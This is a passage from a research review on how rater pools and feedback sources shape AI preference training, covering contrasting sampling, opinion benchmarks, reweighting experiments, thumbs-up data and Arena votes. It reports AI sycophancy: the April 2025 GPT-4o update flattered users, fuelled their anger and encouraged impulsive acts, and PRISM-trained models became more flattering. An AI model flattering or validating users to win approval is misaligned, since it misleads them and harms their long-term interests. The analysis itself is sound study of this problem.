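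A preference dataset can only record choices between the answers in it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. Suppose half the raters are in each group, but the model has produced two secular replies, one warmer than the other, and 70% of each group choose the warmer one. The data will show no difference between the groups. A pool of only religious raters, or only secular ones, would have produced the same 70%, so a better sampling frame would not have helped with this pair. The reward model would also have to extrapolate to score a religious reply, because no rater saw one.

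This is range restriction in the answers rather than in the people judging them. In the Ultimatum Game, researchers who sampled students missed the refusal of generous offers. Here, researchers can sample the right people and still miss a preference because the answers vary too little to reveal it.

Developers usually produce candidate answers by running a model several times on the same prompt. Each run is independent, so if a model nearly always gives one kind of answer, the candidates will probably all be of that kind. When GPT-4o received the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", its four replies all began "Of course!" and nearly all asked what was on the user's mind. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each word, didn't reliably widen the range of values in the replies, because different words can express the same attitude.

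Zhang and colleagues propose asking for contrasting answers instead, which they call negatively correlated sampling. The model writes all four answers at once, with an instruction that they should "represent diverse values". GPT-4o's replies included a suggestion to talk through the task, a suggestion to start with five minutes of work, and a reminder that life isn't all about productivity. Although the instruction never mentioned traditional or survival values, the average share of four-answer sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60% across models, and the average share with at least one survival answer rose from 30% to 53%.

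Independent sampling would require many answers per prompt to get the same variety. If 15% of sets of four contain a traditional answer, and the chance is the same for every answer, then about 4% of answers are traditional. A developer would need to sample 23 answers per prompt for a 60% chance of getting a traditional one. The real number would be higher, because some prompts almost never produce a traditional answer.

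### Training on contrasting answers

To test whether this variety matters for training, the researchers paired opening prompts from PRISM with three sets of candidate answers: answers from repeated runs of Llama, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and contrasting answers from Llama alone. An AI judge then acted as a rater with one fixed value, for example by always choosing the most traditional answer. The researchers trained two Llama models on these choices, and the same judge compared the trained models' answers with those of the original models.

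The table gives results for the larger model, which was trained first on the chosen answers and then with direct preference optimization. A win rate of 50% means no overall movement towards the value, according to the judge.

| Value the judge rewarded | Llama, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | Llama, contrasting answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
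| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |

The judge applied the same preference throughout, so inconsistent raters can't explain the poor results for independent answers. When answers expressed a value equally, the judge's choice between them was arbitrary, and training on arbitrary choices teaches a model very little. Using 21 models instead of one hardly helped, since the models mostly had similar tendencies. Contrasting answers gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, training method and model. The exception was the smaller model when the researchers put examples of survival choices in its prompt instead of training it.

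An AI judge with a single value is much more consistent than a group of people, so the gains with human raters would probably be smaller. The test also covers only the two dimensions on which the researchers already knew ordinary answers were too similar. They acknowledge that their evidence for contrasting sampling is weaker than their evidence against the usual method.

Contrasting sampling is limited by the range of answers the model generates. Even with the new instruction, 40% of sets had no traditional answer. A model may also write clumsy answers for views that rarely appear in its output, and raters who hold those views may reject the answers because they are badly written. When the contrasts do work, they reveal disagreement among raters but don't show how to resolve it.

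### The dataset and its raters

Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the first turn of each conversation, raters chose among three contrasting answers and a default one, and in later turns among four contrasting answers. The researchers told them to rely on their own opinion and ignore what the company might value. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study disagreement directly. Raters also explained 44% of their choices.

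A data-labeling platform recruited these raters separately from the YouGov survey and paid them between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. The target population was users of generative AI in each country. The researchers gave the platform target figures for age, gender, education and ethnicity, but the pool did not match them. In India, 69% of raters were men. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that some needed help by video call. Raters in every country needed some English to follow the instructions.

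After a second wave of recruitment, the researchers used an algorithm designed for selecting citizens' assemblies to choose a balanced subset of 2,215 raters. The subset comes within ten percentage points of the targets for age, gender and ethnicity, and mostly within five. But balancing those three traits did little to balance others. In the United States, 77% of raters in both the full pool and the subset had finished a degree or gone on to graduate study. Left-leaning Americans outnumbered right-leaning ones by about two to one in the full pool, and by slightly more in the subset. The researchers warn against treating the subset as fully representative.

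### Opinion polls as a yardstick

Commissioning a national survey of model answers is expensive, so most researchers have compared models with polls that already exist. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, turned 1,498 questions from Pew polls of American adults into a test called OpinionQA. They compared the probability that nine models gave to each option with the answers of the public and of 60 demographic groups. Their score for a question is

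$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

where $N$ is the number of options and $W$ is the least average distance that the model's probabilities would have to move along the answer scale to match people's answers. A score of 1 is a perfect match. With two options, the score is simply 1 minus the gap between the two shares.

This score penalizes a model for being one-sided as well as for favoring the wrong answer. Suppose 55% of the public answers yes. A model that gives yes a 35% probability scores 0.80, even though it favors the minority answer. A model that gives yes a 99.9% probability favors the majority answer but scores only 0.55.

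The distinction matters for the study's best-known result, that human feedback moved OpenAI's models towards the views of liberal, educated and well-paid people. The table compares davinci, trained only on text, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI also trained with human feedback.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
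| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The later model matched all four groups less well, but its match with liberals and high earners fell the least. The match fell for every group partly because the model typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. A representative rater pool might not have prevented this, since training can also exaggerate the majority view in such a pool.

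In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the method to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew and the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic model, whose answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. Its answers were also one-sided. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of about 1%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

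Newer models show a similar pattern. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared answers from models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with World Values Survey answers from 66 countries. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.86. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.90 for the United States, 0.82 for China and 0.79 for Egypt when the questions were in English.

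These polls are an indirect guide to what people want from a chatbot. A person who tells a pollster that God is very important may still want a secular answer about productivity. In the YouGov survey, countries did not differ on everyday prompts along the value dimensions that separate them in polls. A model's multiple-choice answers may also differ from what it writes in conversation, so Zhang and colleagues tested free-form answers.

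### Reward models and the advantage of the middle

A reward model is closer to the raters than a finished chatbot is, so it might show their opinions more clearly. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models, mostly with data gathered in the third quarter of 2024. Each model scored every possible answer to a survey question, and Elle converted the scores into probabilities with the multi-option version of the Bradley-Terry formula. Overall agreement with PRISM's participants ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 and depended mainly on the reward model. But on OpinionQA, the seven models tended to rank demographic groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Telling a reward model to answer as a member of a particular group made almost no difference.

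A shared ranking could come from similar opinions among the raters behind these models or from the scoring method itself. On a two-option question, a reward model that had learned nothing about opinions and gave both options the same score would score 0.95 for a group split 55 to 45, and 0.70 for a group split 80 to 20. Any reward model with fairly even scores would therefore appear to match groups better when their members disagree. Elle found that people with more extreme political ideologies were among the worst matched, as this explanation would predict.

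Liu, Kaneko and Chu compared how closely a model matched each country's opinions with how closely the average of all countries did. DeepSeek-R1 scored high for Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia, but the worldwide average matched them even better. The high scores showed that these countries' opinions were typical.

### Where a gap can come from

Even a well-measured gap between a model and the public doesn't show that the rater pool caused it. The text a model learns from before rater feedback also contains opinions, and some people write much more of it than others. Santurkar and colleagues found that all nine models matched people over 65 poorly, including the models that had learned only from text. The lack of respondents that age in InstructGPT's rater survey therefore may not explain the poor match. Santurkar and colleagues caution that they can't infer who the raters were from a model's opinions,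 because OpenAI had not published the data behind its products. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) found that four small open models diverged from the same groups of raters. They suspect that the training text is the cause, but did not test this directly.

The Anthropic model's American outlook could have come from its training text, which was mostly English, or from its human feedback, which came mainly from North Americans. Its written principles worked against such an outlook by encouraging it to consider perspectives from outside the United States. Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of training on human feedback and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model matched. If the raters had been the main cause, more training on their choices should have strengthened the match with Americans. The result counts against that explanation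 for one old model, but feedback from a different pool might still have changed whose opinions it matched.

Changing the prompt alone can change how well a model matches national opinion. When Liu, Kaneko and Chu asked DeepSeek-R1 the questions in Chinese, its score for China rose from 0.82 to 0.85. When they also told it to answer as a Chinese person and gave it five examples of real Chinese survey results, the score reached 0.90, the same as its ordinary score for the United States. The earlier Anthropic model had not moved towards Russian, Chinese or Turkish opinion when Durmus and colleagues translated their questions, so the effect of translation varies between models or ways of asking.

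Company policy is another possible explanation. A firm that wants its chatbot to suit everybody may tell raters, or the model itself, to avoid religious language unless the user brings up religion. The model's answers would then look secular whoever the raters were. The 21 models in the YouGov study came from several companies, and their common lean could reflect similar policies, similar training text or similarly educated raters. To isolate the raters' effect, a researcher would have to train copies of one model on ratings from different pools and keep everything else the same.

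## Experiments that change or reweight the rater pool

Several research teams have trained copies of the same model on different people's ratings, or changed how much each person's ratings counted, and compared the results. Most found small effects. One study reports a large advantage for a demographically balanced panel, but a proof in the same paper gives good reason to think that balance explains only a little of that advantage.

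### Classifiers trained on different people's labels

The simplest experiments used classifiers, models that sort items into categories. In *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics*, Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020) used Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers had labeled as personal attacks or not. They compared men with women, native with non-native English speakers, people under 30 with people over 30, and people with at most a high school education with people who had more. For each comparison, they chose comments that at least six people from each group had labeled, and trained three sets of 20 classifiers on those same comments. One set used six labels per comment from the first group, another used six from the second group, and the third used three from each group, so the sets differed only in their labels.

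Classifiers trained on men's and women's labels did not differ significantly, but those trained on labels from groups that differed in language, age or education did. The table shows the language results as F1 scores, which are high only if a classifier finds most of the attacks and raises few false alarms.

| Labels used for training | Score on native speakers' labels | Score on non-native speakers' labels |
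|---|---|---|
| Native speakers' | 0.814 | 0.818 |
| Non-native speakers' | 0.768 | 0.786 |

Al Kuwatly and colleagues take a significant difference between classifiers trained on different groups' labels as evidence that the groups hold different norms. If differing norms were the only cause, each classifier should predict its own group's labels best. But classifiers trained on native speakers' labels predicted non-native speakers' labels better than classifiers trained on non-native speakers' own labels did. Similarly, classifiers trained on the less educated group's labels did better at predicting both groups' labels. So one group's labels may simply have been easier to learn from. The significance test also compares training runs that reuse the same comments and a limited set of raters, so with enough runs even a trivial difference would become significant.

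Eckman and colleagues cite the Wikipedia study and one other as evidence that models make different predictions when trained on, for example, women's or men's labels. The Wikipedia study found no such difference for gender. The other, *How Does the Crowd Impact the Model?* (Perikleous, Kafkalias and colleagues, 2022), describes models trained to guess the gender, race, attractiveness and trustworthiness of people in 597 photographs. The researchers trained separate models on labels from men, women and four racial groups so that students could compare the models' answers, but they published no performance figures. Each photograph had at most four raters, and only 6% of the raters were Latino. If Latino raters did an average amount of work, they supplied about 140 of the 2,370 responses, so most photographs had no label from them. Differences between the models could therefore come from the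 amount of data as well as from the raters' views.

### Copying the labels of an under-represented group

A simulation can test a correction more cleanly, because the researchers know what the population thinks. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* uses one to test Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), which duplicates ratings from under-represented groups. The researchers started with 3,000 tweets, each with 12 real labels, and used the labels to calculate the share of people who found each tweet offensive. They then invented a population that was half lenient and half strict. Lenient people were less likely than that share to call a tweet offensive, and strict people were more likely by the same amount. The researchers varied this amount from 5 to 30 percentage points.

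Suppose 70% of the population finds a tweet offensive and the amount is 20 points, so lenient people call it offensive 50% of the time and strict people 90%. The four pools in the simulation would then give these shares on average:

| Pool | Lenient labels per tweet | Strict labels per tweet | Share calling it offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 | 70% |
| Skewed | 6 | 3 | 63% |
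| More skewed | 9 | 3 | 60% |
| Adjusted | 6 | 3, each counted twice | 70% |

The researchers trained a small language model, RoBERTa, on each pool's labels. The skewed pools barely changed its F1 score but worsened its calibration, meaning its predicted probabilities were further from the shares of people who found the tweets offensive. The F1 score barely changed because a skewed pool changes the majority verdict only on tweets that divide people fairly evenly. In the example, all four pools have a majority for "offensive", so a yes-or-no test would give the same result for each, although two of the percentages are wrong.

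In preference training, the same fall from 70% to 60% would halve the reward gap between two answers without changing which one is preferred. A developer who checked only how often the reward model picked the preferred answer wouldn't notice.

Duplicating the strict raters' labels restored calibration for offensive language to about the representative pool's level. But the copies add no information, so by Kish's formula the adjusted pool's 12 labels per tweet are only as precise as eight separate ones.

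The method didn't help with hate speech, which was much rarer, and over part of the range the representative pool had the worst calibration. The researchers attribute this to the rarity of the label and the design of their simulation. The design alone could produce this result. If nobody originally saw hate speech in a tweet, the simulation can make strict people 20 percentage points more likely to see it, but it can't lower lenient people's probability below zero. The representative pool would then call the tweet hateful 10% of the time and the more skewed pool 5%, while the correct answer would still be zero. When the original share of people who saw hate speech was between 40% and 60%, this problem didn't arise, and the representative and adjusted pools did better for hate speech too.

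The simulation also guarantees the condition that weighting requires, because strict raters in the pool judge tweets exactly as strict people outside it do, and the researchers know who is strict. A developer who knows only raters' age and sex can't count on this.

### A citizens' assembly drawn from PRISM

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* tests a correction on real ratings. Sana, Wu and Wells treated the people in PRISM as volunteers for a citizens' assembly and drew a panel by lottery to resemble American adults. They set quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. Each category's share of the panel had to be within a tenth of its share of the population, so a group that made up half of American adults needed between 45% and 55% of the places. The quotas applied to each trait separately, not to combinations of traits.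 The largest panel that could meet them all had 145 members.

Many panels could meet these quotas, and a careless way of choosing one might give some people almost no chance of a place. Sana and colleagues used LEXIMIN, an algorithm for selecting citizens' assemblies. It assigns a probability to each of a set of valid panels and then draws one. It sets the probabilities to make the lowest chance any person has of being selected as high as possible, then the second-lowest, and so on. People with the same seven traits have the same chance.

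Suppose eight people from group A and two from group B volunteer for a panel of four, which needs two from each group. Both people from group B are certain to get a place. LEXIMIN would give each person from group A a 25% chance, because unequal chances would leave someone with less than 25%.

The researchers used the lottery in two ways. For the *hard panel*, they drew one panel and trained only on its members' 5,737 preference pairs. For the *soft panel*, they kept all 57,750 pairs from 1,394 raters but weighted each rater by their chance of selection. In the example, group A raters would get a weight of 0.25 and group B raters a weight of 1, the same four-to-one ratio that post-stratification would give. Both methods counted each rater equally before any weighting.

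The two methods have the same training objective on average. Let $L_i$ be the model's average loss on rater $i$'s pairs, which measures how badly it predicts that rater's choices, and let $\pi_i$ be the rater's chance of selection. The hard panel's objective is the average of $L_i$ over its $k$ members. If the researchers repeated the lottery many times, rater $i$ would be on a share $\pi_i$ of the panels and contribute $L_i/k$ each time, so the average objective would be

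$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i L_i$$

The soft panel's objective multiplies each $L_i$ by $\pi_i$ and divides the sum by the total weight. Every panel has $k$ members, so the selection probabilities sum to $k$ and the two expressions are identical.

To compare the methods, Sana and colleagues trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters by direct preference optimization. They started from versions that had learned only from text, so that Meta's own preference training wouldn't affect the results. They also trained models on the full pool without weights and on PRISM's representative US sample. They tested the models against a 75-clause constitution for AI that members of the American public had helped to draft. GPT-5.2 wrote 3,000 questions, 40 for each clause, and ranked the models' answers to each question five times, in a new random order each time.

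The table shows the largest model's results. The score is the average number of the other four models it beat in a ranking.

| Training data | Raters | Preference pairs | Average uses of each pair | Equal say for each rater before weighting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | Yes | 2.46 |
| US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | Not stated | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | Yes | 2.01 |
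| Full pool | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | No | 1.93 |
| No preference training | None | None | None | Not applicable | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons with the full pool's model, the hard panel's model won 61.8% of the time and the soft panel's model won 52.0%. The hard panel's model also beat the US sample's model 57.6% of the time. The smaller models ranked in the same order.

### Why balance doesn't explain the hard panel's lead

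Sana and colleagues conclude that choosing a representative panel brings a model closer to the public's values than correcting the data afterwards. But the hard and soft panels are designed for the same demographic balance, so if balance were the main reason for the hard panel's success, the soft panel should have done about as well. Against the full pool, the hard panel scored 11.8 points above an even split and the soft panel only 2.0. Panels with the same objective on average can still produce models of different quality, because training isn't a simple average and any one panel can be unusual. Still, most of the hard panel's lead must come from something other than the balance it shares with the soft panel.

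The researchers suggest that the hard panel beat the US sample because LEXIMIN protects people with rare combinations of traits and treats similar people alike. Neither property can explain why the hard panel beat the soft one, whose weights come from the same lottery. Both properties also concern people's chances of selection before the draw, so they don't ensure that the one panel drawn includes many people with rare combinations.

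Repetition is a more likely explanation. Every model received 3,538 training updates, enough to go through the full pool's pairs twice but the hard panel's about 20 times. Among the trained models, those with fewer pairs scored higher. The starting models had never learned to behave like chatbots, and repeated training on a small set of pairs may have taught them to do so more firmly. GPT-5.2 would probably give that behavior higher scores on almost any question, whoever the raters were.

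Sana and colleagues tested a related explanation, that the models trained on less data had changed more. They measured how far each model's parameters had moved from their starting values, which was 0.275% for the hard panel and 0.240% for the full pool. They then retrained the hard panel's model with 2,200 updates and the US sample's with 2,100, which made the changes about equal. The models' ranking stayed the same, and the hard panel's lead over the full pool on the four-point scale fell only from 0.53 to 0.50.

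This control counts against the size of the change as the explanation for the ranking. So does the result for the US sample's model, which originally changed the most and still lost to the hard panel's. But the control doesn't rule out repetition as the explanation, because even with 2,200 updates the hard panel's model went through its pairs more than 12 times. A model that memorizes a smaller set of pairs can change by as much as one that learns patterns found in thousands of them.

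The result also depends on a single draw of 145 people. The published 95% interval for the hard panel's win rate, 60.2% to 63.4%, reflects uncertainty about the questions but not about who was on the panel. Another draw from the same lottery might have produced a much higher or lower win rate. Comparing the three model sizes can't show how much the draw matters, because all three were trained on the same panel. A more informative experiment would train models on several quota panels and on several groups of 145 raters chosen at random without quotas. If the random groups also beat the full pool about 60% of the time, the quotas would not explain the hard panel's advantage.

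The hard panel's nationality makes the result harder to interpret. Only 56 of its 145 members came from PRISM's US study, while 27 came from the UK and the rest mainly from other countries. The researchers call this a practical compromise that gave them more people to choose from. But this panel, drawn mostly from outside the US study, beat PRISM's own US sample on a test meant to capture American values. Its quotas covered seven traits, compared with three for the US sample, so religion or education may matter more than nationality here. The test may also have mainly measured general answer quality, which Americans are not specially qualified to judge.

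Results from Zhang and colleagues are another reason for doubt. They had a single-minded AI judge choose among PRISM's original answers, and training on its choices gave win rates of only 52% to 62%. The hard panel's 61.8% is at the top of that range, although its members had mixed views and differed from the full pool mainly in demographics. The two studies used different models and tests, so the comparison is rough, but it would be surprising if changing the demographic mix had as much effect as replacing every rater with a single-minded judge.

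### How secure the soft panel's two points are

The soft panel gives a better estimate of the effect of demographic weighting, because its model and the full pool's model learned from essentially the same pairs. But the soft panel also gave each rater equal total weight before applying the demographic weights, while in the full pool, raters with more pairs counted for more. Some of the two-point gain may therefore come from reducing the influence of raters who contributed many pairs, which a developer could do without demographic data. Training a model on the full pool with equal total weight per rater and no demographic weights would separate the two effects.

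The weights were also slightly weaker in practice than in the proof. The training software rescaled them within each batch of pairs, so a batch with only low-weight raters still produced a full-sized update. The number of updates implies batches of about 32 pairs. If a tenth of the pairs should carry half the total weight, they would carry about 46% on average after rescaling. This loss is too small to explain why the soft panel did so much worse than the hard one.

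The published margin of error for the soft panel's 52.0% is 1.4 points, but it is calculated as if the 3,000 questions were unrelated, when they come in sets of 40 about the same clause. Even a correlation of 0.05 between results within a set would increase the margin to about 2.4 points, enough to include an even split. A small real benefit is still plausible, because the soft panel finished ahead of the full pool at all three model sizes, which would happen by luck one time in eight if the sizes were independent.

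An AI judge is also least trustworthy when the gap is small. GPT-5.2's repeated rankings mostly agreed with one another, and the length and order of the answers had little effect, but this shows only that the judge was consistent. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared an AI judge with real people. They invited 530 PRISM participants back to talk to four models and rank them, then had GPT-4o read the conversations and predict each person's ranking. GPT-4o's overall scores for the four models correlated at 0.99 with people's, but it reversed the top two. It identified a person's favorite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on their favorite 69% of the time. GPT-5.2 is a newer model and had a different task, but a similar weakness would matter far more for a 52% win rate than for one of 61.8%.

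### Other retraining experiments

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained language models on one group's ratings at a time. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, and each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts. The answers came from a model without safety filters, so many were offensive. The researchers then trained seven models, using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups being compared.

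Models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 percentage points less toxic than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness scores by 4.9 points, and training on White raters' ratings instead of Black raters' raised them by 4.6 points. These effects were limited to the trait the raters had judged. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings had no significant effect on emotional awareness.

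Models trained on ratings from conservative and Black raters showed less emotional awareness, even though these raters had given the answers higher marks for it. One possible reason is that generous marks reinforce ordinary answers. A developer therefore can't predict how a group will change a model just from whether it tends to give high or low marks.

All seven models learned from the same ratings, so their agreement shows that the effects don't depend on one type of model, but not that a new sample of men and women would produce the same gap. Only 138 of the raters were Black, so the comparison of White and Black raters used at most 690 ratings per trait from each group.

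How the researchers handled disagreement among raters had a larger effect than whose ratings they used. Training on the average of an answer's toxicity ratings made models 22.9 points less toxic than untrained ones, while training on one randomly chosen rating per answer made them 14.6 points less toxic. This 8.3-point difference is more than twice the gap between women's and men's ratings. Both methods leave one rating per answer, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. Majority voting reduced toxicity by 15.8 points. Using only answers on which all raters agreed reduced it by 3.9 points, but this discarded most of the data because raters disagreed on 85% of answers. Recruiting a more varied pool may therefore achieve little if the developer discards the disagreement within it.

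*Population Fidelity* (2026) tested whether fine-tuning models for German or Mexican culture made them better at representing groups within each country's population. Each type of fine-tuning improved the match in only 18 of 48 comparisons for its own country, and on average made it slightly worse. Adapting a model to a culture isn't the same as changing its raters, but the result suggests that training on data associated with a population won't necessarily make a model represent that population.

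Because the PRISM participants returned, Kirk and colleagues could also test the most extreme change in whose ratings count, letting each person's own ratings shape the answers they receive. They trained one Llama model on the pooled ratings of everyone in PRISM. They trained another on the same ratings but had it also learn a short numerical profile of each person. The participants compared both with Meta's standard version, without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale, they rated the pooled model 4.3 points above the standard one, and the personalized model only 1.5 points above the pooled one.

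PRISM contains only about 45 rated answers per person, which may be too few for a model to learn someone's tastes. The small gain from learning each person's own preferences therefore may not mean that changing the pool's demographic mix would add even less. The experiment also had no model trained on a narrow pool, so it can't show that the variety of raters helped the pooled model. Much of that model's advantage came from longer answers, and the advantage shrank when the researchers allowed for length.

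Training on PRISM also made both models more flattering and more likely to act like a friend, and participants rated answers with these traits higher. The researchers worry that this behavior could harm users in the long run. If most of the public shares the participants' preferences, training on ratings from a more representative pool will produce the same behavior.

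## Volunteer votes and user feedback in deployed systems

Most people in the pools described so far were recruited through a contractor, a marketplace or a survey panel. Chatbot companies also learn from users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button and from volunteers who vote on Arena. These pools can be enormous, but people join them entirely by choice, without being recruited.

### From user to thumbs-up

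A person's feedback reaches the developer only if they have access to the product, use it, see a feedback button and press it. Differences between groups multiply across these steps. The table shows this for 10,000 people in each of two imaginary groups.

| Step | Group A | Group B | A for each B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have access | 9,000 | 6,000 | 1.5 |
| Use the chatbot | 4,500 | 1,500 | 3 |
| See a feedback button | 3,600 | 900 | 4 |
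| Press it | 180 | 18 | 10 |

People in group A are at most two and a half times as likely as people in group B to continue at any step, yet group A ends up with ten times as many raters. In the earlier example of blunt and gentle answers, a gap of about this size moved the average from 55% to 75%.

The last step, deciding whether to vote, differs from the others because the user has already read the answer, which can affect that decision. Suppose a candid answer satisfies 70% of users and a flattering one satisfies 60%. Dissatisfied users press thumbs-down 2% of the time in both cases, but satisfied users press thumbs-up 1% of the time for the candid answer and 2% for the flattering one because they enjoy the praise. Thumbs-up then make up 54% of votes on the candid answer and 60% on the flattering one, even though the flattering answer satisfied fewer users. Weighting the votes by demographics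 wouldn't correct this.

Outsiders can't check how large these effects are. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's most detailed account of how it used thumbs data in one update, doesn't report how many users press the buttons or who they are. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) breaks down ChatGPT messages by users' self-reported age and by whether their first names are typically masculine or feminine. The company could presumably break down thumbs data the same way.

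### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. Its responses flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

In training, several reward signals score each answer, and the weight of each signal shapes the model's behavior. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the problem, because that feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers.

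Adding a thumbs signal can change which answer gets the higher reward. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points above the candid one. If the total reward is a weighted average of the two signals, the flattering answer gets the higher reward whenever the thumbs signal has more than a third of the weight.

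Thumbs data were only one possible cause of the sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used more recent data and its memory of past conversations, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and described no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy that signal caused.

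User feedback also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had given the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how they used the product. These users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The testers were a tiny group who knew the company's written guidelines well, which makes them close to Coyne's extension model. They noticed something that didn't show up in the users' ratings.

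### What a representative pool would also have liked

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the failure to too much attention to "short-term feedback". Someone whose chatbot praises a bad business plan may sincerely like the answer today and regret it six months later. Random sampling would not fix this, because randomly chosen users would make the same mistake. Self-selection could also have contributed, if people who enjoy flattery are more likely to press the feedback buttons.

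Evidence from recruited raters supports this second explanation. The returning PRISM participants gave higher ratings to flattering answers, and Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* reports the same tendency among 23,707 people in the United Kingdom and the United States. When one answer was more sycophantic than the other by one standard deviation, its odds of winning rose by a factor of 1.33. Adjusting for each model's overall strength reduced the factor to 1.12, which means the more sycophantic answer would win 53% of otherwise even contests. Training can exaggerate even a small advantage like this. An AI judge scored the sycophancy, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

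Volunteers and recruited raters can have different tastes. *HumT DumT* (2025) found a stronger dislike of human-like tone among PRISM's recruited raters than in volunteer data from LMSYS, the organization that then ran Arena. The people, topics and interfaces all differed, so self-selection is only one possible reason.

OpenAI's test could help separate the two explanations, because usage patterns cover everyone, including users who never press a feedback button. If those users also came back more often to the sycophantic model, self-selection among the people who press can't be the main cause. The company has reported only that the results looked positive overall. It said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which directly addresses the problem of short-term approval. It also planned an early testing phase for users interested in giving feedback, who would be another self-selected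 pool.

### Arena's voters and their prompts

On Arena, a visitor types any prompt and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor can choose either answer, declare a tie or click "both are bad", and learns the models' names only after voting. Hiding the names prevents people from voting based on a model's reputation, and revealing them afterward gives curious visitors a reason to vote.

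*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. The site had attracted over a million visitors by March, so most visitors probably never voted. Chiang and colleagues, who built the site, expected its users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, and 77% of conversations were in English. In 2025 the site, then called LMArena, counted more than three million votes. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* gives a later figure of over five million monthly users in 150 countries.

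Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed Arena's public records from May 2023 to August 2024 in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. The records identify voters only by a code derived from their network address. The busiest 1% of codes supplied 22% of the votes they studied most closely, a far lower concentration than in Anthropic's 2022 data. The records don't include age or education level, so researchers can't weight the voters to match any population.

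These voters select themselves, but their tastes still vary considerably. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimated tastes from 128,317 English-language comparisons, then simulated a service that generates answers from ten models and shows the user one of them. Answers chosen to suit the prompt beat those from the best single model 54% of the time, and answers chosen to suit the user's tastes as well beat them 65% of the time. These results can't show which tastes are missing from the pool.

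Fradkin and colleagues also found that voters most valued accuracy, as scored by an AI judge. Surge AI, which sells paid ratings and so competes with Arena, argues instead that voters reward answers that merely look impressive. It examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It would have disagreed with about half of the votes if they had been cast at random, so this would mean that the votes had almost nothing to do with quality. That is hard to reconcile with Fradkin and colleagues' result, or with the good agreement Chiang and colleagues reported between voters and experts.

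Arena's voters also choose the prompts, which can change a ranking even when they all have the same tastes. Suppose all voters prefer model X to model Y on 70% of coding prompts and 45% of other prompts. If enthusiasts ask about code half the time, X wins 57.5% of their votes. If other voters ask about code a tenth of the time, X wins only 47.5% of theirs. The two groups rank the models in opposite orders, even though they would agree if shown the same answers. The developer should therefore weight votes by type of prompt rather than by group of voters.

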